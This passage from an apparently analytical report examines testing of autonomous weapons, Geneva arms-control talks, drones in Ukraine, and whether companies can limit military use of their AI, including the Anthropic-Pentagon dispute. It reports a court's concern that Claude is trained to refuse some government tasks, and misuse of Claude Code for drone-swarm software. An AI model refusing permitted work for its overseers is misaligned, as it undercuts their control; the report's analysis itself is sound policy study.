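But the expected number of tanks also falls, from 4 to 0.25, so about half of all attacks would still be mistaken. Commanders who ran 16 of the smaller missions to find the same number of tanks would cause the same expected harm. The limits help most when commanders use information about the enemy to choose an area with many tanks and little traffic.

A cap on the number of attacks limits mistaken attacks even if testers missed some of the classifier's weaknesses. If a group of drones may attack only twice, it can make at most two mistaken attacks, however badly the classifier performs. The cap has to apply to the whole group, because 100 drones with a limit of two each could still make 200 mistaken attacks.

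All of this works much better for a government checking its own weapons than for one checking a rival's. An inspector would need the software to verify the counter and the geofence, because looking at the drone from outside would not be enough. Even then, the owner could remove both with an update after the inspector had left.

### Sharing standards without sharing secrets

The broadest intergovernmental commitment to testing is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It says states should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" for well-defined uses, throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features haven't degraded. The Pentagon had already required similar checks in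 Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, so the declaration is good evidence that an American testing rule spread to other governments, at least as a written commitment.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It isn't legally binding and includes no inspections. The endorsing states set up working groups, including one on assurance, but it is unclear how active these have been since the American administration changed in January 2025. Many endorsers are American allies that already tested their weapons. To support the fourth step, somebody would have to show that a government tested more, or fielded less, because it had endorsed the declaration.

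Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). These are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding without first having to trust each other. States could publicly stress the importance of testing, explain how they test, agree on international standards for testing military AI and cooperate on civilian safety research. They could also adopt rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles, modelled on a 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous incidents at sea.

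A shared standard would at least make claims comparable. Without one, a government that tested the detector from the camouflage study on uncovered vehicles could honestly advertise a score of 86.6, while one that tested it on camouflaged vehicles could advertise 56.8. If both had to use the same mixture of vehicles, they would report the same score.

Secrecy limits how detailed such a standard can be. If a government reveals that it tested a drone against nets and branches but not smoke, an enemy will use smoke. States might therefore agree only on general methods, which are easier to follow on paper than in practice. A published process also can't show that testers followed it or that officials acted on the results.

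Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann offered a partial answer in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A state would keep a secret record of each attack and give outsiders a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the record. If investigators later questioned an attack, the state could release the record, and they could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had changed it. The same method could protect test results. But a matching hash proves only that a record is unaltered, not that it was truthful when written or that the state recorded every attack.

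### What governments decided in Geneva

The main talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people. That rule didn't need test standards, because blinding was the purpose of the weapon. Autonomous weapons are harder to regulate this way, because whether they hit the right target depends on their performance.

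The experts adopted a final report by consensus in September 2026 after three years of work. It includes prohibitions on weapons that can't comply with the law of war and affirms the need for human control and judgment. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

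These properties would give a testing rule much of its content. A government can run tests without setting a pass mark or showing that the weapon is predictable. Another late change weakened the duty to understand the weapon. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before adoption, records the chair explaining that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the draft would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". On a literal reading, a clear manual might satisfy this wording even if the commander never reads it.

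The chair kept that idea when he presented the adopted report the following week. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, he described measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life but didn't mention testing specifically. Austria regretted the late deletions. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take.

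The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to finish on the 20th, but ran into the following morning. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed during the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

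The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide its legal status later. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that supporters will have to pursue one elsewhere.

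The outcome only weakly supports the claim that test standards spread restraint. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to one, so many states want common rules. But two of the states with the most advanced weapons resisted them, and the final report lost some of its most useful language about testing.

On the last day of the September talks in Geneva, the chair recorded that the agreed definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, but intended use matters under the Pentagon's Directive. Anduril's Altius drone, which its chief executive says could fly a whole mission alone, might therefore be autonomous under the Geneva definition and semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's. If a rule required extra tests for autonomous weapons, the drone might need them under one definition but not the other.

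### What Washington and Beijing have said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

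The statements suggest that both governments see some value in publicly endorsing human control, but they aren't yet evidence of restraint, because neither government would have to change a weapon to comply. American policy already counts a commander's decision before launch as human judgment, even if nobody can stop the missile afterwards. China could interpret "human control" just as broadly. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment that the White House put in writing. A drone strike involves many smaller decisions, from choosing the area to confirming the target, and the public accounts of the Shenzhen talks don't specify which of them a person must make.

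## What is the evidence that assurance makes autonomous weapons easier to field?

Test results that lead one official to restrict a weapon may give another the confidence to approve it. Assurance could help bring autonomous weapons into service by making an unproven controller usable, giving officials a procedure they can finish, and turning moral objections into engineering problems. How many weapons this adds depends on what governments would do without assurance, and the war in Ukraine provides some evidence about that.

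### Making an unproven controller usable

The AI-flown X-62A is the clearest example of how a monitor can remove a technical obstacle. Engineers could keep rewriting its flight software because the aircraft's own limits and its safety pilots protected it from the AI. But the X-62A was a test aircraft, and nobody has publicly shown that a runtime monitor helped an autonomous weapon enter service.

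There is better evidence that doubts about performance hold military AI back. Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at the Pentagon's AI centre, told a workshop that the lack of performance guarantees would make fast deployment difficult, according to NIST's *AI Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary Report*.

Russia and Ukraine both struggled with drones that used machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a video from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both countries turned instead to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets a pilot keep control despite jamming. Unreliable autonomy therefore kept people in control for longer, at least on those drones.

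The Lancet needed better target recognition. A flight-safety monitor would not have helped, because the drone was presumably within its flight limits when it targeted the debris. But such a monitor can make a weapon easier to field without improving its target recognition. Suppose a drone's neural network sends a dangerous flight command once in 100 hours, and an air force will let the drone fly beside crewed aircraft only if such commands get through less than once in 10,000 hours. A monitor that misses 1 dangerous command in 200 lowers the rate to once in 20,000 hours, so the drone qualifies, even though its target classifier still wrongly flags 1 in 100 civilian vehicles.

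Better targeting could also loosen the rules on human control. Just Security notes that policies limiting what a weapon may do by itself often exist because of its remaining technical limitations. A rule adopted because a classifier is poor, rather than out of a belief that a person should make the decision, may be dropped once the classifier improves.

### A procedure that officials can finish

The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09 expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group. Several experts expected the new version to speed up work on autonomous weapons, even though it looked like more regulation. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* that he thought it was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers", who could now see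 which steps and criteria lay ahead.

Scharre said that the 2012 version had required a review without explaining how to get one, so a programme manager might not have known whom to ask. Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* that the working group would "put the paper package together" for the senior officials who decide. He also played down the changes and said that the Directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

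Some of the "green light" came from looser rules rather than clearer ones. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defense. Under the new exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, the robot would not need senior review to fire at enemy tanks it happened to meet. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but tanks usually have people in them. Scharre noted that another change lets a person supervise an exempt defensive weapon remotely over a network. Exemptions like these make a weapon easier to field by removing a check, so they aren't evidence that assurance itself helps.

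Human Rights Watch published its critique with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It welcomed the new requirement that designs keep attacks within a geographic area, but warned that the more specific procedures might accelerate development. For that warning it cites an email from Klare, so it isn't independent support for what he told Breaking Defense. Its other objections are its own:

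- The Directive bans nothing, allows urgent waivers and leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined.
- It covers only the Pentagon, although the CIA has also used armed drones.
- It allows approved sales abroad, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapons.

Under the clause on sales, one American approval could lead to use by several armies. Human Rights Watch also objected that the definition of an unintended engagement now refers to force "against" unintended targets instead of force that damages them. It feared the Pentagon would no longer count harm to civilian infrastructure near a target. This objection is weaker, because the definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

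If the old procedure was an obstacle, reviews should have started soon after the rewrite, and apparently they did. The first report that the process had begun dates from August 2023, seven months after the new text came out. The timing fits Klare's prediction but doesn't prove that the rewrite was the cause, because the technology had also matured and the Pentagon announced its Replicator drone programme that August. A working procedure also gives officials their first real chance to refuse a weapon, and the public doesn't know how often they have done so.

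### Testing as a way to speed adoption

*Building Trust through Testing*, an October 2020 paper by former officials Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz, called for better testing of military AI. It argued that robust testing would increase trust in the technology and therefore speed up its deployment, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper was written for WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that Flournoy led, and Haines became director of national intelligence three months after it appeared.

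Chefitz and Haines thought that the Pentagon's test system was good but poorly suited to machine learning. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, their main recommendations were research with companies and universities, a body in the defense secretary's office to coordinate testing, and a framework that matches the amount of testing to the risk. Chefitz wanted the Pentagon to borrow simulation methods and safety standards from private industry, and to learn from accidents with self-driving cars. Haines asked whether the Pentagon could meet high standards without letting procedure hold back innovation.

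The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) later used similar language in a 2023 presentation, which listed "Accelerate the delivery of weapons that work" as one of the office's aims. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, also combined assurance with faster adoption.

These documents are strong evidence of what people hoped testing would do, but weak evidence that it did so, because none of them compares approval times before and after a change in testing. Testing can also reduce trust in a system by exposing its flaws. Flournoy wanted the Pentagon to pay people to attack its own AI systems, since a real enemy would try to corrupt their data and make them malfunction. If those attackers succeeded, a responsible commander would have less confidence in the system. Better testing can therefore speed up or slow down fielding, depending on how good the weapon is and whether officials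 act on the results.

### From moral objections to engineering problems

Better engineering answers only some of the reasons people may have for opposing an autonomous drone. Suppose one critic opposes it because it wrongly flags 1 in 100 civilian vehicles. If engineers reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000, that critic may have little left to object to. Another critic believes that a machine should never choose which people to kill. No error rate, however low, answers this objection, but people meeting to discuss test results may never raise it.

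Human Rights Watch makes both kinds of objection. It wants governments to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and to regulate the rest. The Directive is meant to minimise failures, but says this doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replies that never engaging may be the right answer for the weapons it wants to ban. It also noticed that the 2023 version removed several references to "control". A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The change made the text tidier for the people who apply it, but also removed a term that many of the Pentagon's critics base their case on.

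People can also change the debate by keeping the language of safety while lowering the standard it refers to. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". They contrast it with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the wartime atomic bomb project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that experts should calculate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life.

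Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies no longer clearly separate setting such a limit from showing that a design meets it. They cite a Google DeepMind framework in which a safety case helps to set the target. The danger is that the drone's developer could measure 1 wrong flag in 100 and then adopt that rate as the target, which the drone would always meet.

They find a similar shift in the meaning of "red-teaming". In security work, the term means a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and responds to intruders. AI companies use it to mean probing a model to see whether it produces harmful answers. An official who hears that a model has a safety case and has passed red-teaming may assume that it meets the older standards, and approve it for that reason.

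The paper shows convincingly that the vocabulary has changed, but it doesn't trace any particular weapon's approval to that change. Many of the company frameworks it criticises concern catastrophic risks from general models, and their writers may not have had weapons approval in mind. Its closest military example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the task force chose broad capability tests over established safety methods, and the Pentagon then set up a unit for rapid experimentation.

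They also argue only that diluted assurance makes weapons easier to field. They defend traditional safety engineering and think its standards would keep many AI systems out of military use. They warn that diluted standards could spread back to civilian life, because military standards can set precedents for civilian ones. A weak test accepted for a targeting program might later seem good enough for a power station.

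### Would the weapons be fielded anyway?

The effect of a good test depends on what officials would do without it. Suppose engineers offer ten weapon designs, six sound and four dangerous, and a test passes all the sound ones and one of the dangerous ones. Officials then field the seven that pass, whereas without the test cautious officials would have fielded none and hurried officials all ten.

Ukraine seems to have tried an autonomous attack with little or no assurance around mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode", with instructions to attack whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people then sent piloted drones to check the results and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

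The main source for the story is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. None of these accounts describes earlier trials of the targeting software, so the mission was apparently the test. Even if all ten drones had attacked only lawful targets, their true error rate could still have been about one in four. Operators could use the piloted drones to count bodies afterwards, but not to tell whether a soldier had been trying to surrender.

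Ukraine did not go on to use this widely. Small Wars Journal describes the mission as a one-off and says Ukrainian rules forbid full autonomy in the final choice of target. But Ukraine has automated nearly all the steps around that choice. In June 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a combat test of an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the work of shooting down a Shahed attack drone. The operator picks the target and clicks once. The developer went from prototype to combat use in less than a year, according to InternetUA's *В Україні випробували дрон, який збиває "Шахеди" майже без участі людини* (2026).

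Russia has gone further with the V2U, an attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukrainian defence intelligence as saying that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". Russian forces were then using it near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports signs of use from February 2025, with Russia testing and deploying the drone at the same time. One Telegram post put the number of flights at 30 to 50 a day. These details come largely from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Captured drones show fairly well what the software can do, but not how often it chose a target without help.

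The most detailed evidence comes from the attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* interviewed Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the wreckage, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without sending any radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, one of them unencrypted. It held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

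*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. The evidence still has gaps, because reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The operators had also chosen the petrol station, and the drone is thought to have chosen only what to hit there.

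Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If so, Russia was testing them in an inhabited city, which is cruel and also a poor way to test, because a drone without an antenna can't send back a record of what it recognised. Some of the drones failed to explode, so Ukrainian investigators may have learned more about their faults than the Russian developers did.

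Developers of such weapons don't need much specialised help. The Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars, and Russian buyers can get it through resellers. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped a Russian group that was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones (The Insider, *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation*, 2026). The project is evidence that the group intended to build such a weapon and had access to good tools, but not that it had a working one.

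These cases are good evidence that governments at war will not wait for assurance before they try autonomous weapons. They are weaker evidence about large-scale use. Meduza reports that, until now, the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to follow a target that an operator had already chosen. The reported V2U flights are an exception, if the count is right. A government may need no assurance for its first hundred autonomous attacks and still want much better evidence before it relies on the weapon for thousands.

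### Fewer accidents per mission, more missions

Assurance can make each mission safer but still increase the total number of accidents, because it can also lead to more missions. Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions a year with autonomous attack drones, and 1 in 100 ends in an accident, meaning a harmful crash or a mistaken attack. If assurance halves that rate to 1 in 200, and commanders then trust the drones enough to fly 3,000 missions a year, the army will have 15 accidents a year instead of 10.

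The general rule is:

total accidents = number of missions × accidents per mission

Tripling the number of missions and halving the accidents per mission multiplies total accidents by 3 × ½ = 1.5. But assurance isn't responsible for all of the increase if the army would have flown more missions anyway. The table compares the 15 accidents with the number that would have happened without assurance.

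| Missions flown without assurance | Accidents without assurance | Accidents with assurance | Effect of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 5 more |
| 1,500 | 15 | 15 | None |
| 2,000 | 20 | 15 | 5 fewer |
| 3,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 fewer |

Assurance that halves the accident rate therefore reduces the total number of accidents only if the army would have flown more than half of the missions without it. If assurance cut the rate by 90 percent, the total would fall as long as the army would have flown more than a tenth of the missions anyway.

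The kind of accident matters too. Suppose the original ten accidents were six crashes and four mistaken attacks, and the army fits a flight monitor that prevents five of the six crashes. This halves the accident rate. After the number of missions triples, there are three crashes and 12 mistaken attacks, so mistaken attacks have tripled even though the monitor works as its designers promised.

However, some of the new missions may replace attacks by other means. If the 2,000 extra missions replaced artillery strikes that also caused one accident per 100 strikes, the army would avoid 20 artillery accidents. Its total accidents from both weapons would fall from 30 to 15.

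Russia is probably near the bottom of the table, since it attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones it was still testing. Better assurance of those drones might have saved lives without adding many attacks. The United States may be nearer the top. It isn't known to have fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and its officials ask for test evidence before they approve one, so more of its future missions may depend on assurance. That could change quickly in a major war, when commanders might seek waivers for weapons they would otherwise have tested longer.

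These totals count only accidents, so they exclude deliberate attacks on civilians. A commander who ordered such attacks would also benefit from a drone that crashes less often.

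## Can researchers and companies decide whether their safety work is used in weapons?

An engineer who thinks her collision monitor will make attack drones easier to field may want to keep it out of them. She can refuse military money, work under civil-only funding rules, forbid weapons use in her licence, join an industry pledge or write limits into a contract. These steps give her some control over her own work, but she has power over an army only while it needs something she can withhold.

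### Refusing the money

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, has turned down military funding for decades. Refusing the money lets him choose whom he works for, but military engineers can still read his papers.

Researchers and employees can have more influence as a group. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The same year, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other contractors continued the work, and a year later Maven detected the vehicle in the American strike near Barisha.

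Refusal can stop a project only if nearly everyone capable of doing the work refuses. If ten companies could supply a targeting program, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten would refuse would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. The army would therefore probably find a supplier.

### Civil-only funding and licences

Projects funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, must focus exclusively on civil applications. The EU pays for defence research through a separate fund. Officials apply the civil-only rule to a project's purpose, not to every later use of its results. A university could therefore win a grant for a monitor on delivery drones and publish the design, and a missile maker could copy it. The rule would have more effect on joint projects such as NASA's Resilient Autonomy, in which the Pentagon took part from the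 start.

Rules that limit research to peaceful or civil uses can change. Many German universities have adopted "civil clauses" that commit them to peaceful research, but Bavaria banned these clauses in 2024. In 2025 the European Commission proposed opening the next EU research programme to work with both civil and military uses.

Licences can restrict how software is used after its release, but open-source licences can't exclude weapons, because the widely accepted definition of open source rules out restrictions on any field of use. Some AI developers therefore write their own licences. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the researchers had no permission, but it had no practical way to take the model back. Days later,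 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

Patent and copyright owners have to discover a violation before they can sue over it, which is difficult when the weapon is secret. Even if they discover that the US government is using their invention or code without permission, they can generally claim compensation but can't get a court order to stop it.

### The robot makers' pledge

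In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible. They worried that armed robots would damage public trust in the industry. They said they did not object to the existing technologies that governments use for defence.

The pledge bound only the companies that signed it. Ghost Robotics, which had allowed another company to mount a rifle on its robot dog a year earlier, did not sign. The Chinese company Unitree did sign, but in 2024 Chinese soldiers used a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of its products in a military exercise. Unitree said it didn't sell to the military. If so, the company kept its promise and somebody else armed its robot, perhaps after buying it from a dealer.

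### Why mathematics and standards are hardest to restrict

A robot maker can at least refuse an order, but a mathematician cannot stop weapons developers from using a proof she has published, because they need neither her permission nor her help. Copyright protects the wording of her paper but not the method in it, and patent law generally excludes mathematics as such. US export controls mostly exempt published research.

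The condition that makes a safety filter slow an aircraft near the edge of its safe set can be written in one line. An engineer who understands it can write new code for a missile, so a licence on the original code wouldn't prevent that use. ASTM also sells its runtime assurance standard to anyone, so Shield AI could adopt it without asking the NASA engineers whose work shaped it.

When researchers stop their work, what they have already published remains public. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program for finding objects in pictures. In February 2020 he announced that he had given up computer vision research, partly because of its military uses. Other researchers published a new version of YOLO about two months later.

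A researcher could keep a method secret, but then other engineers couldn't check it for errors or use it to make cars and airliners safer. She can therefore best restrict it before publication, when she knows least about who will use it.

### Two limits in a contract

Contract terms bind the army directly, at least on paper. The biggest public test of such terms so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's AI model, Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

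American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In his January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

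Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said they needed guardrails that didn't yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

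Amodei gave a different reason for the other limit, on mass domestic surveillance. He called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and argued that where it is legal, the law hasn't caught up with AI.

Two days before the statement, Hegseth had met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

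Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. The same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to him about a new contract draft.

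The limits that caused all this were only promises. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms on military systems. If the military had secretly broken those terms, the company might never have found out.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court filing, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit decided the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September.

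| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Evidence about Claude | Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model after delivery, and nothing suggests that it would sabotage one. | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which has refused some government tasks. |
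| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful. | The exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one. |

The difference in wording probably explains part of the disagreement. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is hard to call an adversary, but "any person" plainly includes a supplier. The judges also read similar events differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin noted that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, that the company had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection.

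The refusals were also less clear-cut than they may sound, because the example that the government's lawyers repeatedly raised in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the national security version. Still, a commander can reasonably worry about a model whose developer has trained it to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

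Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Samuel Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) that the court will probably agree. No decision appears to be public as of early December, so the September ruling stands.

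Neither court said that suppliers can make the Pentagon keep buying on their terms. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI company it likes. A complete win would therefore protect Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but it wouldn't keep AI out of autonomous weapons.

Michael said in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work that used Anthropic's models had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

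### Not reliable enough, or wrong in principle?

Amodei's two limits would respond differently to better engineering. A refusal based on unreliability has the form "no, while the error rate is above t", where t is the highest acceptable rate. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 1 civilian vehicle in 100 as a target, the supplier would accept 1 in 10,000, and research halves the error rate every h years. The refusal then lasts for:

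T = h × log₂(current error rate / t)

The current error rate is 100 times too high, so it must halve about 6.6 times (log₂ 100) to reach the threshold t at which the refusal ends. If the rate halves every year, the refusal lasts about six and a half years. If safety researchers double the pace of progress, it lasts a little over three. A refusal on principle has no such threshold, so no test result can end it.

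Anthropic's limit on weapons is mainly of the first kind, and the joint research it offered would have brought the end of that limit closer if it had succeeded. The limit and the offer are consistent, just as an engineer can close a weak bridge and offer to strengthen it. But the limit on surveillance is largely a matter of principle, because a more accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective without making it any more democratic. The company's own account doesn't separate the two kinds so clearly, since it also told the California court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

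A conditional refusal is practical because the army learns what would change the supplier's mind, but only if the supplier names a threshold and a test. Amodei's statement included neither, so the two sides could look at the same results and disagree about whether Claude was ready. A researcher who objects to autonomous weapons on principle takes a risk if she argues only that they are unreliable, because her colleagues could fix the faults and defeat her public argument without addressing her real objection.

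In practice, objections based on principle don't always outlast technical objections, which better engineering can answer. After the Maven protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025 because its leaders had changed their minds.

### How other companies settled

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the terms OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved.

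The contract limit is narrow, because a commander's decision before launch can satisfy Directive 3000.09, and the contract wouldn't obviously forbid what the weapon does after launch. The cloud restriction may matter more. A drone can't reach a distant model after the enemy has jammed its radio, although the model could still choose targets for drones that remain connected. In an internal memo quoted in the California ruling, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", but he was writing about a direct competitor.

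The terms for Grok, xAI's model, are less clear. Vincent reports that military users of Maven have tried Grok and found it fast. The Pentagon had said that it would contract only with companies that accepted any lawful use, so xAI presumably accepted that condition. Some employees of these companies wanted stricter terms. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked for similar limits on the military use of Gemini. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

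### Who should set the limits?

Trump and Hegseth argued that such decisions belong to the president and the American people. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own rules, soldiers might have to check several contracts before using one system. A company with worse motives than Anthropic's could also use the same power to favour a foreign customer. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. That would be unworkable during a missile attack.

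Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that declines to sell doesn't have a veto if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. The objection is stronger when the buyer has no alternative. Michael later called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

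The word "lawful" also leaves much unspecified. The law of war sets no maximum error rate for target recognition, and the Directive is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. An elected government has the authority to fill these gaps. Until it does, a supplier that knows how its model fails may have good reason to withhold the model from a particular task, much as a manufacturer may refuse to certify an engine for an aircraft it wasn't designed for.

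### Working inside

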